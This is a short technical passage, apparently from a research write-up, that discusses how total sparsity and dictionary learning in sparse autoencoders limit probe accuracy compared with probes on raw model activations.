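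Total sparsity matters more, and it can hurt probes in two ways. First, it discards activations that probes could use. Gallifant and colleagues got better classifiers by keeping 50 activations per token instead of 20 from the same SAE. Second, training an SAE to keep few activations affects the dictionary it learns. With BatchTopK, probes got worse once L0 rose beyond a certain point, which discarding alone would not explain, since a higher L0 keeps more activations. OpenAI's scores on 61 tasks, measured before any activations were discarded, followed the same pattern.

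Total sparsity is the most likely main limit for SAEs with a k of 20 to 64, with much of the harm coming through badly learned latents. The dictionary remains a limit even at higher L0. Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest L0 available for each of three dictionary sizes, and their SAE probes still fell short of probes on raw activations, although the limit on Q explains part of that gap. It is uncertain how much of the harm at low L0 comes from the cut and how much from the dictionary, because each of these L0 sweeps used probes trained on only one side of the cut.
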